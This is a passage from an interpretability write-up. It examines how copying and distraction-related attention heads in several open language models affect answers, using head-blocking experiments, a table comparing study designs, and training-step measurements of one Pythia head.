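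Kukreja and colleagues' copying heads also had little influence on the answer. The researchers put a helpful sentence containing "Berlin" before the question, then blocked eight copying heads from reading that sentence. The logit of "Berlin" fell by 0.07 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.08 in Mistral-7B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B. The sentence had raised that logit by roughly 0.5 to 1 in these three models, so the eight heads account for perhaps 9% to 15% of that increase, but they account for none of it in Pythia-6.9B.

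Kukreja and colleagues found other heads that accounted for much more of the damage from irrelevant text. They selected heads that attend to the irrelevant text and contribute less to the correct answer when it is present. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the context recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. The heads promote words from the irrelevant sentence, but "Berlin" loses support mainly because they contribute less from the question, rather than because the copied words lower its logit. An analyst with only the OV matrices would see that the heads copy "Computers" and would probably conclude that copying caused the damage.

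A head's importance also depends on the rest of the model. The 21 harmful heads in Pythia-160M did much less harm later in training, and as a group they eventually began to help. Dahiya and Blondin don't report whether the heads' copying scores changed over the same period.

### What each design can show

| Design | Example | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
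| Weight score | self-logits of head 10.7 | what the head would write if it attended to a token | whether it attends, and how much the output matters |
| Observation on text | head 10.7 on OpenWebText | that the head writes this where it does attend | whether the model's predictions depend on it |
| Source swap | name swap in Pythia | that the output depends on the identity of the source | whether the model needs these heads |
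| Removing or replacing output | 50 heads in Qwen3-8B | that predictions depend on the heads | whether the heads copy or do something else |

No row can replace the others. For example, head 8.9 eventually corrects Pythia-160M's mistake by suppressing the repeated name. After 2,000 training steps, when the model performed worst, the head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention and lowered that name's logit by only 0.03. We can't tell from these two figures whether the head already had a suppressing OV matrix that it wasn't using, but we could find out with a sign-reversed recovery test at that stage.

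By step 3,000, the head's attention to the second "John" rose to 0.85, and its push against the name was 1.34. By step 5,000, its attention fell to 0.69, but the push grew to 4.59. Per unit of attention, the head was suppressing the name about four times as strongly as at step 3,000, although some of that increase may reflect vectors growing larger throughout the model. Both copying scores ignore scale, so neither would have changed if the OV matrix had only grown.
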